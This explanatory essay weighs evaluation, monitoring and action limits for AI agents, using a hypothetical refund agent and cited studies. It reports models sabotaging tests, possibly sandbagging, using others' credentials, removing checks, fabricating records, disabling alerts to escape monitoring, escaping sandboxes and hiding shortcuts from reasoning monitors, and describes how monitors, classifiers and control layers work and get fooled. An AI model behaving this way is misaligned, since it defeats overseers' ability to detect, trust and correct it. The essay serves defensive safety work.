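A plain count of failures ignores near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use them in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model would respond with the harmful behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, and extend the trend to larger numbers.

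For example, the riskiest of 100 queries might have a 1 in 1 million chance of producing a harmful answer, the riskiest of 1,000 a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the pattern continued, the riskiest of 10 million queries would have a 1 in 10 chance. The testers would expect harmful answers after launch, although they had probably seen none in testing.

Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts work for up to a thousand times as many queries as in the test, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry or seeking power. This improves greatly on the 3/n bound, but a forecast from 3,000 queries would still cover only 3 million, or three days of use for a service that handles a million a day. The testers must also know which behaviour to measure, and the queries after launch must resemble those in the test. Fraudsters who keep changing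 their approach would break the second condition.

OpenAI takes a different approach and searches for rare failures. *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents, AI systems that keep changing a task and its surroundings to find a version where the model misbehaves. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that got in their way, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. This kind of search can take far fewer trials than random testing to show that a failure is possible, but it doesn't measure how often real users would run into it.

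### Models that recognise tests

All of these methods assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. If it behaves well only when it suspects a test, 3 million clean trials do not show that it will behave well in use.

Models sometimes notice that they are being tested. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be an evaluation. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting such remarks gives only a minimum for how often models recognise tests.

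How recognizing a test affects the results is less clear. OpenAI found that models which often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, although one would expect models to behave better when they think someone is grading them. Its experiments suggest that part of the explanation is what the model believes the test is for. Gemini secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned an evaluation and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't, a difference far too small to be meaningful with so few runs.

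So recognition can make a model look better or worse than it is, and a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the score. But OpenAI found that models with better test scores also tended to do better in production, so a developer could use the scores to choose between two models even if it couldn't trust them as failure rates.

The evidence of deliberate sandbagging is weaker. OpenAI's own biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed a slight decline in one group of tasks, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi's best guess is that the model recognized it was being evaluated and deliberately underperformed. That may be right, but the results could also differ because the tasks were different or because one team was better at eliciting the model's abilities.

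### Tests that don't resemble use

Even a model that never suspected it was being tested would face different situations after launch than in testing. Many tests consist of a single question, while people who want something harmful often work towards it over several messages. Anthropic warns that a model may handle the first message well but the fifth badly.

Real users also give odder instructions than testers do. OpenAI describes a user who told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

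One remedy is to build tests from real use. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue from the same point. For agents, another model simulates the tools' replies. If those replies are inconsistent, the model under test may work out that the environment is artificial. A shop can do something similar with its old customer emails, though before it launches its first agent it has no record of how customers talk to one.

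Testers also often examine the model separately from the system around it. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh describe an imaginary support chatbot for a company's staff. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. One component adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis. A language model then responds to the supposed crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about ordinary stress, even though each component might pass its own test.

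Neumann and Singh add that each company in the chain usually sees only the parts it manages. The shop's developer has tested the model but not the shop's instructions or refund code. The shop knows its own code but can't see how the developer's filters work. Testing the complete agent would reveal many of the bad results, though Neumann and Singh point out that it may not show which part caused them.

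### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

In August 2026 Anthropic used all three kinds of evidence to argue that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what their makers intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that:

- the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, which is a claim about capability
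- severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely to run through all of a model's behaviour, and the expected harm from other kinds is low, which are claims about tendency
- monitoring and other defences would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave, which is a claim about safeguards

The company called the overall risk low. The Next Web notes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company had called the risk very low in February.

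Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

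They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", because they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. How much a pass should reassure anyone depends on how often a misaligned model would also pass. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that an aligned model would pass the assessment 95% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers the 10% only to about 8.6%. If a misaligned model would pass just 5% of the time, a pass lowers it to about 0.6%. The developer would publish the same passing result in both cases.

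A misaligned model can pass an evaluation by recognizing that it is being tested. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage and warned that such recognition might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment. Anthropic's August report lists the same problem among its limitations.

The October review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

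METR had much more access for a second review, which covered Anthropic's claims about AI speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable. Unless tests of tendency and safeguards also improve, a future report could contain as much evidence as this one but justify much less confidence.

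### The argument for building evaluation first

Supporters of evaluation can accept all these limits and still argue that it should come first. They argue that nobody can decide how strong a control should be without knowing the hazard, that only evaluation can prevent a release, and that the other layers need testing before anyone can rely on them.

**Sizing the controls.** Suppose the shop considers having staff approve every action. At one minute each and $20 an hour, approving 100,000 actions a month costs about $33,000. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, the approvals could prevent $50,000 in losses, which justifies the expense. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, they could prevent only $500. The choice of control also depends on the kind of failure. Lynch and colleagues point out that a model that fails to detect a fraud needs different safeguards from one that detects it and helps anyway.

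The best objection is that some controls don't require such knowledge. The shop can set its payment cap based on how much it can afford to lose in a day, which doesn't depend on the model. The cap may also be cheaper than the test, since showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 trials without a failure.

The reply is that someone must still foresee which kinds of harm to limit, which is harder with a general-purpose model than with a refund agent that has a short list of tools. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi explains that Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected partners because it could find unknown security flaws in essentially all major software. The company could not have learned of that ability from a list of the model's tools.

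Even for the shop, a short test can save money. Suppose it is losing $50,000 a month and doesn't know whether the cause is bad refunds, which a cap would reduce by 90%, or disclosed records, which a permission would reduce by 90%. Each control takes a month to build and does nothing about the other problem. If both causes are equally likely, a test that correctly identifies the cause saves money as long as it takes less than half a month. If the test would take longer, the shop would do better to guess, build one control and then build the other. Before launch, the test only delays the release and takes up the testers' time.

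Of the three layers, only evaluation can keep a dangerous system from reaching users. In a statement that thezvi reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

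But evaluation is not the only way to prevent a release, because an organisation can withhold a system before testing it. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* cites a report that one purpose of the delay was to let the government finish building its testing framework, so the block came before the test was complete.

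A better version of the premise is that evaluation gives people a reason to stop blocking an agent. A shop that keeps every untested agent offline is safe from those agents but gets no use from them, and without tests it can only guess which ones to allow. This version holds if someone is willing to act on a bad result.

A test that finishes just before public release also comes too late to guard against harm from the developer's own use of the model, which often begins earlier. Anthropic's risk report treats catastrophic harm from outside use as unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. If that is right, the most important tests belong in the separate review that Anthropic conducts before internal use.

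**Testing the other layers.** METR's exercise inside Anthropic is good evidence for this premise. It showed that the monitors could be fooled with little effort, which nobody could have known until someone tried, and it pointed to a fix.

The objection to this order is that nobody can test a monitor before it exists, so the need to test monitors can't be a reason to finish evaluation before starting on them. Some controls also need very little testing. For example, a programmer can check a payment cap in an afternoon by requesting refunds above and below the limit, with no AI model involved.

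Supporters can reply that testing a monitor requires examples of what it should catch, and that evaluation is the safest source of them. For example, when OpenAI's auditor agents bring out a failure, the company checks whether its safeguards would detect and contain it. This is a good argument for monitors, and it justifies collecting a modest set of bad behaviours early on, but it doesn't justify delaying the payment cap.

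A test before launch also can't show that a safeguard is still switched on afterwards. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons didn't run on a set of contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026. To catch a gap like that, someone has to periodically send a forbidden request through every live channel and check whether the filter stops it.

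## Monitoring in use and the case for building it first

The shop's tests end when it launches the refund agent, and monitoring becomes the main way to find out what the agent does with real customers. How much harm monitoring prevents depends on what the monitor reads, how well it distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones, and whether anything stops the agent after an alarm.

### What a monitor can read

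An agent at work leaves several kinds of evidence:

- Inputs are the customer's messages and anything the agent's tools return, including hidden instructions.
- Outputs are the agent's replies.
- Actions are its tool calls, such as a request to pay $60.
- Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is text in which the model works through a problem before it answers or acts.
- Internal activity is the set of numbers the model computes as it produces each word. A small classifier called an activation probe can look for worrying patterns in them.
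- Network traffic shows which other computers the agent's machine contacts, whatever the agent reports.

A company that rents its model from a provider can read the model's inputs, outputs and actions, and can log the traffic on its own machines. It usually can't read the model's internal activity, and it may get only a summary of the model's reasoning.

Actions are the most direct evidence, because an agent can't issue a refund, for example, without sending a payment request. But each action may look harmless on its own. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, warns that an agent could build up data, credentials and influence through steps that are each allowed. To catch this, a monitor needs the history of the agent's actions as well as the latest one.

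Giving a monitor more information can also make it worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a blocking monitor for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic excludes these because an explanation might lead the monitor to allow a deletion, or a web page might contain instructions that mislead it. When Anthropic tried including both, the monitor did worse on a test set of harmful actions. However, if the agent cancels "job abc123", a monitor without tool results can't check whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

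### Who judges, and what happens after an alarm

Fixed rules are the cheapest judges, followed by small classifiers, large language models and people. Developers often put them in sequence, so that the expensive judges see only what the cheap ones find suspicious. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for the company's own agents. It has four layers before a person gets involved:

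1. Activation probes screen the agent's activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, at the price of false alarms.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened from the full transcripts, and can run code to examine the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert someone, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report.

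NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI also sends the reviewer model a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass. If the probes missed one harmful act a day, this sample would include one about every 20 days. That is too slow to prevent much harm, but the sample lets OpenAI estimate how much the probes miss.

After an alarm, the system might block the action, pause the agent, withdraw its access or put a report in someone's queue. Claude Code's monitor blocks the action and gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. If nobody is there to ask, the program ends.

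Attempts to stop an agent can also fail. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical operator who suspends a military logistics system. The main screen confirms the order, but a second agent, to which the first had delegated some work, keeps redirecting shipments through another service. A deployer should therefore test whether it can stop an agent as well as whether its monitoring detects problems.

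### Blocking and after-the-fact monitors

Suppose an attacker hijacks the refund agent and makes it pay a $60 refund every two seconds, or $1,800 a minute. Every monitor in the table detects the attack, and they differ only in when the payments stop.

| Monitor | Time until payments stop | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | None | $0 |
| Continuous, after the fact | 18 minutes | $32,400 |
| Hourly review | Up to 1 hour | Up to $108,000 |
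| Nightly review | Up to 24 hours | Up to $2.6 million, or whatever is in the account |

In one September case, OpenAI took eighteen minutes to raise an alarm and have a person start looking at it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That is fast, but starting to look at an alarm does not by itself stop the agent.

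The gap between a nightly review and a blocking monitor is much smaller when harm builds up slowly. If a fraudster makes one false claim a week, the nightly review lets through at most one more refund than the blocking monitor would. It may do better, because it can compare claims from many conversations and doesn't have to produce a result within a second.

Blocking also makes every action wait for the check, and a false alarm interrupts an honest customer, while one in a nightly review only wastes a reviewer's time. Anthropic limits the delay by letting Claude Code read files and edit those inside the user's project without a check, since users can review and reverse those edits. Most other actions still wait. The refund shop could do the same by letting lookups run immediately and holding payments until they are checked.

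### False alarms at a million actions a day

A monitor can have a low error rate and still produce mostly false alarms. For example, a large service's agents might perform a million actions a day, 10 of them harmful. If the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, it will produce about 10,000 false alarms a day and 9 correct ones.

- True alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
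- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01%, there are still 9 true alarms but only about 100 false ones, so about one alarm in 12 is real.

These alarms have to be read by people. The next table is based on reviewers who spend five minutes on each alarm and work eight hours a day, so each reads 96 alarms a day.

| False-alarm rate | Alarms a day | Share that are real | Reviewers needed |
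|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 104 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 1 in 112 | 11 |
| 0.01% | About 109 | 1 in 12 | Just over 1 |

In general, if h is the share of actions that are harmful, c the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = (h × c) / (h × c + (1 − h) × f)

When harm is rare, better detection barely raises the share of alarms that are real. A monitor that caught all 10 harmful actions would still raise 10,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 111,000.

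At the 1% rate, a reviewer would see a real case about once every 12 working days, and it is hard to stay careful through the thousand false alarms between cases. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important ones, and 71% report burnout. If tired reviewers dismissed half of the real alarms, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions would in effect catch 45%.

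The refund shop has a much easier problem because harmful actions are 100 times more common there, at 1 in 1,000. Its agent takes 100,000 actions a month, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 80% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones raises 1,079 alarms, 80 of them correct. Reviewing every alarm takes 90 hours, which costs $1,800 at $20 an hour and prevents $40,000 of losses, provided the shop holds the payments until they are reviewed.

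A second check can lower the false-alarm rate. If the first monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, and a slower one clears 99% of those, the combined rate is 0.01%. The second check will also clear some harmful actions by mistake. Anthropic measured both effects in its Claude Code monitor. The quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. With the second stage added, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%.

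At a million actions a day, a 0.4% false alarm rate would still produce 4,000 false alarms. This is tolerable for Claude Code because the alarm goes back to the agent, which usually needs only one retry. It would be a serious problem if each alarm ended the session, since an agent that took 100 checked actions would have about a one in three chance of being wrongly stopped.

### Constitutional classifiers from 2025 to 2026

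The best-documented blocking monitors are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which stop its models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company writes a "constitution" that describes permitted and forbidden content, and uses it to generate training examples for the classifiers. In the version described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's output as the model wrote it. According to Anthropic, that version increased compute use by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

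The output classifier read each answer without the question, so attackers could have the model disguise an answer to look harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the pair of classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together. This worked better but used 50% more compute. They then put a model that needed less compute in front of it, and finally replaced that model with an activation probe, which adds almost no compute because it reuses numbers the main model has already computed. In the final version, the probe reads all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The two scores together determine whether the system refuses.

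| Version | Computing cost, compared with the older design | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 28% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

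The clearest result is that the final version uses about a fortieth as much computing as the single classifier. Anthropic puts the total at about 1% of the computing needed to run the model.

The improvement in security is less certain. Attackers found one serious weakness in the final version in about 198,000 attempts, and one case is too few to show that it is safer than the two versions before it. But they found 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts across the three newer versions, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design, so some real improvement is likely. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the main testing programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find general methods for defeating the two-stage version.

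Most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% probably came from something other than the final design, because the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic when the researchers measured it themselves.

The probe and the separate classifier made less correlated errors than two separate classifiers did, and combining them worked better than combining the two classifiers. This finding is useful well beyond weapons. An organisation that wants a second monitor should look for one that works differently from the first, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same cases.

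These low false-alarm rates may not carry over to AI agents, because a wrongful $60 refund looks much like a proper one, while a request for help with a nerve agent differs from almost everything else people ask.

### How well monitors of agents perform

Measured results for Claude Code's monitor depend heavily on the test:

| Test | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|
| Attacks written by Apollo Research, after Anthropic improved the monitor | 93% |
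| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 89% |
| 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions | 83% |
| Outside stress test with deliberately unclear permissions | 19% |

The first two figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which also reports that paid human testers stopped only 13.6% of the same dangerous commands. The 83% figure is probably closest to ordinary use, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 70% to 91%.

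The last figure comes from BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which summarises an outside test of an earlier version. The test placed things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things it wasn't. The monitor stopped about 30% of the actions that reached it, so part of the failure came from harmful edits that Claude Code never sends for checking. The rest fits Anthropic's own review of the monitor's misses, which found that in most cases the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

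Another way to measure a monitor is to run the same attacks with and without it. Trajectory Labs did this for Anthropic with 72 attacks that hid instructions in material the agent would read. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's blocking monitor on, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI has since released a newer version of that monitor. Against the newest Claude models, no attempts succeeded with auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so we can learn little from this test about how much Anthropic's monitor helped.

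After-the-fact monitors are harder to evaluate because nobody knows how much they miss. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of its internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions raised moderate alarms, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real session reached the highest level. Human reviewers can comfortably handle that load of about seven alarms a day. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. That is encouraging, but it is a fairly easy test because employees can report only what they notice.

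### When training teaches a model to leave things out

OpenAI's reviewer model relies partly on the agent's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models often write plainly that they are about to cheat, so another model can flag it. But when researchers penalised such thoughts in training, the models still cheated in most cases and left their intentions out of their reasoning.

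Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar effect in a small training run, separate from any released model. The run penalized the model for taking shortcuts, meaning getting a high score without properly doing the task, and the penalty also applied to the model's reasoning. According to the report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

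Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 solutions used a shortcut at the start, and that the 26% rise in signs of shortcuts means 126 did by the end. The number of shortcuts the model mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have seen shortcuts fall by about a tenth, although the total rose by about a quarter.

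The penalty is the likely cause, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the penalty. This was one small run, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI had recommended in 2025 that developers avoid putting strong pressure on a model's reasoning. But a developer can do this by accident, as Google did, and a shop that rents the model can't easily find out, so it shouldn't rely on a reasoning monitor alone. A monitor that reads only actions, like Claude Code's, works the same whether or not the model mentions its plans.

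Reasoning can also become less useful for monitoring without a training mistake. Zvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often defeat a reasoning monitor when it has an incentive to, with some loss of performance on hard tasks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now checks how well monitors can read each model before release.

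Training can also make a model easier to monitor. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to say when a hint had influenced its answer. They then trained it on tasks that rewarded following hints to wrong answers. Afterwards, 6% of its responses were undetected shortcuts, compared with 88% for a model trained without the first step. The model still took shortcuts, but a monitor could see most of them. Hints are a simple case, and a model might disclose more complicated ways of cheating less often.

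### The argument for building monitoring first

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that incidents result directly from an agent's actions, so the moments when it acts are critical points for intervention. Srikumar and Nguyen add that the need is growing quickly, reporting that the share of agents' tools that can change something, such as by editing files or moving money, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

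The argument for putting monitoring first has three premises:

1. Nobody can foresee all the ways an agent will fail in use.
2. People can't contain or correct a failure they don't see.
3. Evaluation and limits both need data that monitoring supplies.

The first premise is hard to deny. Srikumar and Nguyen cite major companies' products that passed safety testing but still had serious flaws, including one in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract a user's files by sending an email. But a failure that testers didn't foresee may get past the monitor too, and a monitor that flags anything unusual is likely to raise many false alarms. Broad limits, such as the daily cap on refunds, also protect against some failures that nobody predicted.

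Verma (2026) defends the second premise in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written after a summer in which agents broke out of tests and reached real systems. She argues that people can't contain or control what they can't see, and that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do.

This claim is too strong in general, because it depends on how capable the agent is compared with its limits. The shop's payment code refuses a $5,000 refund whether or not anybody is watching, and a refund agent has little chance of rewriting that code. The claim is much more convincing when the agent might get around the limit. A strong programming agent with broad access, for example, might rewrite the code that restricts it. If a model escapes its sandbox and nobody notices, the sandbox gives false reassurance. OpenAI drew this conclusion from one such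 escape in July, and now monitors its frontier models in most settings instead of relying on sandboxes alone.

Correcting harm requires knowing about it. A shop can't apologise for a leaked address, replace a password or close the gap in its rules if it never learns that anything happened.

Anthropic's work gives the third premise good support. The 52 real cases in its test came from sessions where an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards, and testers would have struggled to invent such cases in advance. Records of ordinary refunds also help in setting limits, because they show where a cap would stop honest customers. But a shop can learn much of this by reading its logs for a week, without first spending four months on a complete monitoring system.

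### Where close monitoring matters most

Partnership on AI judges the need for real-time detection by stakes (how serious a failure would be), reversibility (how easily someone could undo it) and affordances. Affordances are what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing and combining its own tools or remembering earlier sessions.

The refund agent has fairly high stakes because it handles money and customer records. Its payments and emails can't be reversed. Its affordances are narrow, with three fixed tools and, if the shop sets it up that way, no memory between conversations. The framework would therefore support monitoring payments and record lookups closely and worrying less about complicated failures that develop over weeks. An agent that summarises meetings would need far less monitoring.

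The framework is useful for comparing deployments, but it doesn't show that monitoring should come before limits. A cap or a required approval also protects against irreversible actions. Partnership on AI itself recommends layering several controls because no single control will catch everything.

### Objections to monitoring first

**A monitor that cannot stop the agent only makes a record.** Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes a case in which an agent switched off the alerts and a monitor kept recording findings that no one received.

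Partnership on AI avoids this objection by defining real-time detection as detection that must either halt the agent or pass the case to a person. But a monitor that can halt a refund needs a point in the shop's code where the request waits for a decision. Once that point exists, a programmer can add a payment cap there with little extra work, while a good monitor still needs examples, tuning and testing. This is a practical reason to build the waiting point and the cap first and add the monitor later.

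**Review is too slow to stop fast harm.** In the hijacking example, the loss under continuous monitoring was $32,400, even though the monitor worked perfectly. A cap of $5,000 a day would have limited the loss to $5,000 without any detection. A blocking monitor would have done better than both, but only if it recognised the attack. If it had a 17% chance of missing the whole attack, and only the nightly review caught what it missed, the expected loss could reach about $440,000. Adding the cap would reduce the expected loss to at most $850.

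**The cost of monitoring grows with use.** A monitor has to examine every refund, while a cap costs about the same for a thousand refunds as for a million. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can add costs comparable to those of running the agent. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank that would have to store and process every step of its agents' work, with the data scattered among companies that don't share it.

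The computing part of this objection is now much weaker. Suppose the agent takes a million actions a day at one cent each, for a daily cost of $10,000. Monitoring would add $2,370 a day at the 2025 classifiers' rate of 23.7%, but only about $100 at the new rate of about 1%. Human review is now the larger expense. Reviewers paid $20 an hour would cost about $16,700 a day with a 1% false-alarm rate, which is more than the agent itself, but about $180 with a 0.01% rate.

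Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording less detail and concentrating on high-risk agents. They also cite the network security practice of logging one packet in 1,000. Such sampling suits attacks that generate a lot of traffic but would work poorly for rare, single actions. With 10 harmful actions a day, logging one action in 1,000 would capture a harmful one every 100 days on average.

The objections are much weaker when someone else has already built the monitor. In August 2026 Anthropic made its blocking monitor the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and stopped charging those users for it. Suppose the refund shop could rent a general monitor that took a week to connect and removed only 30% of the loss, because it had no information about the shop's refund policy. Under the ordering rule, the rented monitor would remove 120% of the loss per month of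 building, compared with 90% for the cap. The shop should therefore connect the monitor first, though this would save only about $3,750 compared with starting on the cap.

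## Control of consequences and the case for building it first

A monitor protects the shop only against the bad refunds it detects. Limits set in advance apply to every refund, whether or not anyone suspects it. Undoing a refund still depends on somebody noticing the problem, but they have more time to notice it than the monitor does.

### Limits before the agent acts

Besides spending caps and required approvals, the shop can restrict its refund agent in several ways:

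- Least privilege gives the agent only the access its job requires, such as the current customer's record and no others.
- Short-lived credentials are digital keys that expire after a few minutes or a single use, so a stolen one soon becomes worthless.
- An allowlist sets out the permitted choices, and the software refuses everything else. The shop might allow refunds only to the card that paid for the order.
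- Rate caps limit the number of refunds an hour.
- Network isolation lets the agent's machine reach the payment processor and the order database but no other computer.

Ordinary software can check several of these limits together just before a tool call runs. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, calls this pre-action authorisation. For a refund, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Check that the agent's credential is valid and active.
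2. Check that the credential covers refunds.
3. Look up the refund policy, and refuse the call if there isn't one.
4. Refuse the call if the sum is above the limit, the currency is unsupported or the stated reason isn't on the list.
5. Otherwise, allow the refund. Record the decision either way.

The check took a median of 53 milliseconds on a cloud server, not counting network time. If the shop checked all 100,000 of its agent's monthly actions, the checks would add about an hour and a half of waiting.

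### Undoing or repairing harm afterwards

In staged execution, the agent prepares changes on a copy or in a queue before they take effect. A backup lets staff restore an earlier state (rollback). A delay before a payment settles gives staff time to cancel it. Shutdown prevents further harm but does not undo past harm. Compensation makes up for harm without reversing it, as when a shop sends a voucher to a customer it has overcharged.

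*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Somebody must have recorded the full earlier state, whoever is responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. If the agent marks an order as returned by mistake, a shop with a backup can usually meet all three. A paid refund fails the second condition, because the shop can't take money back from the customer's card on its own authority. An address sent to a stranger fails the third, even if the shop has a backup.

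Many tools make changes that are hard or impossible to undo. Waghmare and Sufi rated 203 tools that can change something and put 115 of them (57%) in the least reversible of five classes. The ratings are drafts and describe the tools available, not how often agents use them. One of the researchers, with AI help, reviewed a sample that also included read-only tools. Of the 148 ratings from that review, 75 matched the draft, 67 were less reversible and six were more reversible, so the draft may overstate how reversible the tools are.

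Restoring a backup can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file removed the agent's edit but also erased work someone else had added later. Merging the two versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but the software had to leave conflicts between overlapping edits unresolved.

Rolling back an agent does not undo its effects. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the information an agent holds from the changes it has made in the world. If the shop restores the agent's memory to this morning's state, this afternoon's refunds are still paid, and the agent may pay them again because it no longer has a record of them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, warns of this danger and reports that only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any rollback mechanism. The shop can prevent double payment by giving each refund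 a number, storing the numbers outside the agent and refusing any refund whose number has already been used.

When an action can't be exactly reversed, engineers can plan in advance how to compensate for it. *POLAR* (2026) describes an earlier system, SagaLLM, that prepares a compensating action for each step of a task and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. POLAR works out a recovery sequence before the agent acts, so a person can inspect it before giving approval. For a refund, the last step might be to bill the customer, who could refuse to pay.

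### One wrong refund, limit by limit

Suppose a customer falsely claims that the $60 headphones arrived broken. In one version the agent requests a $60 refund. In the other it also gets the sum wrong and requests $600.

| Limit | $60 refund | $600 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Allows it, since the agent needs the refund tool | Allows it |
| Allowlist with only the original card | Allows it | Allows it |
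| No refund above the order price | Allows it | Refuses it |
| Cap of $5,000 a day | Allows it, unless earlier refunds have used up the total | Allows it, with the same exception |
| Network isolation | Allows it, since the payment processor is a permitted address | Allows it |
| Staff approval | Stops it if the employee doubts the story | Stops it if the employee checks the price |
| One-hour hold | Stops it if someone notices within the hour | Stops it if someone notices within the hour |
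| Shutdown after payment | Prevents only later refunds | Prevents only later refunds |
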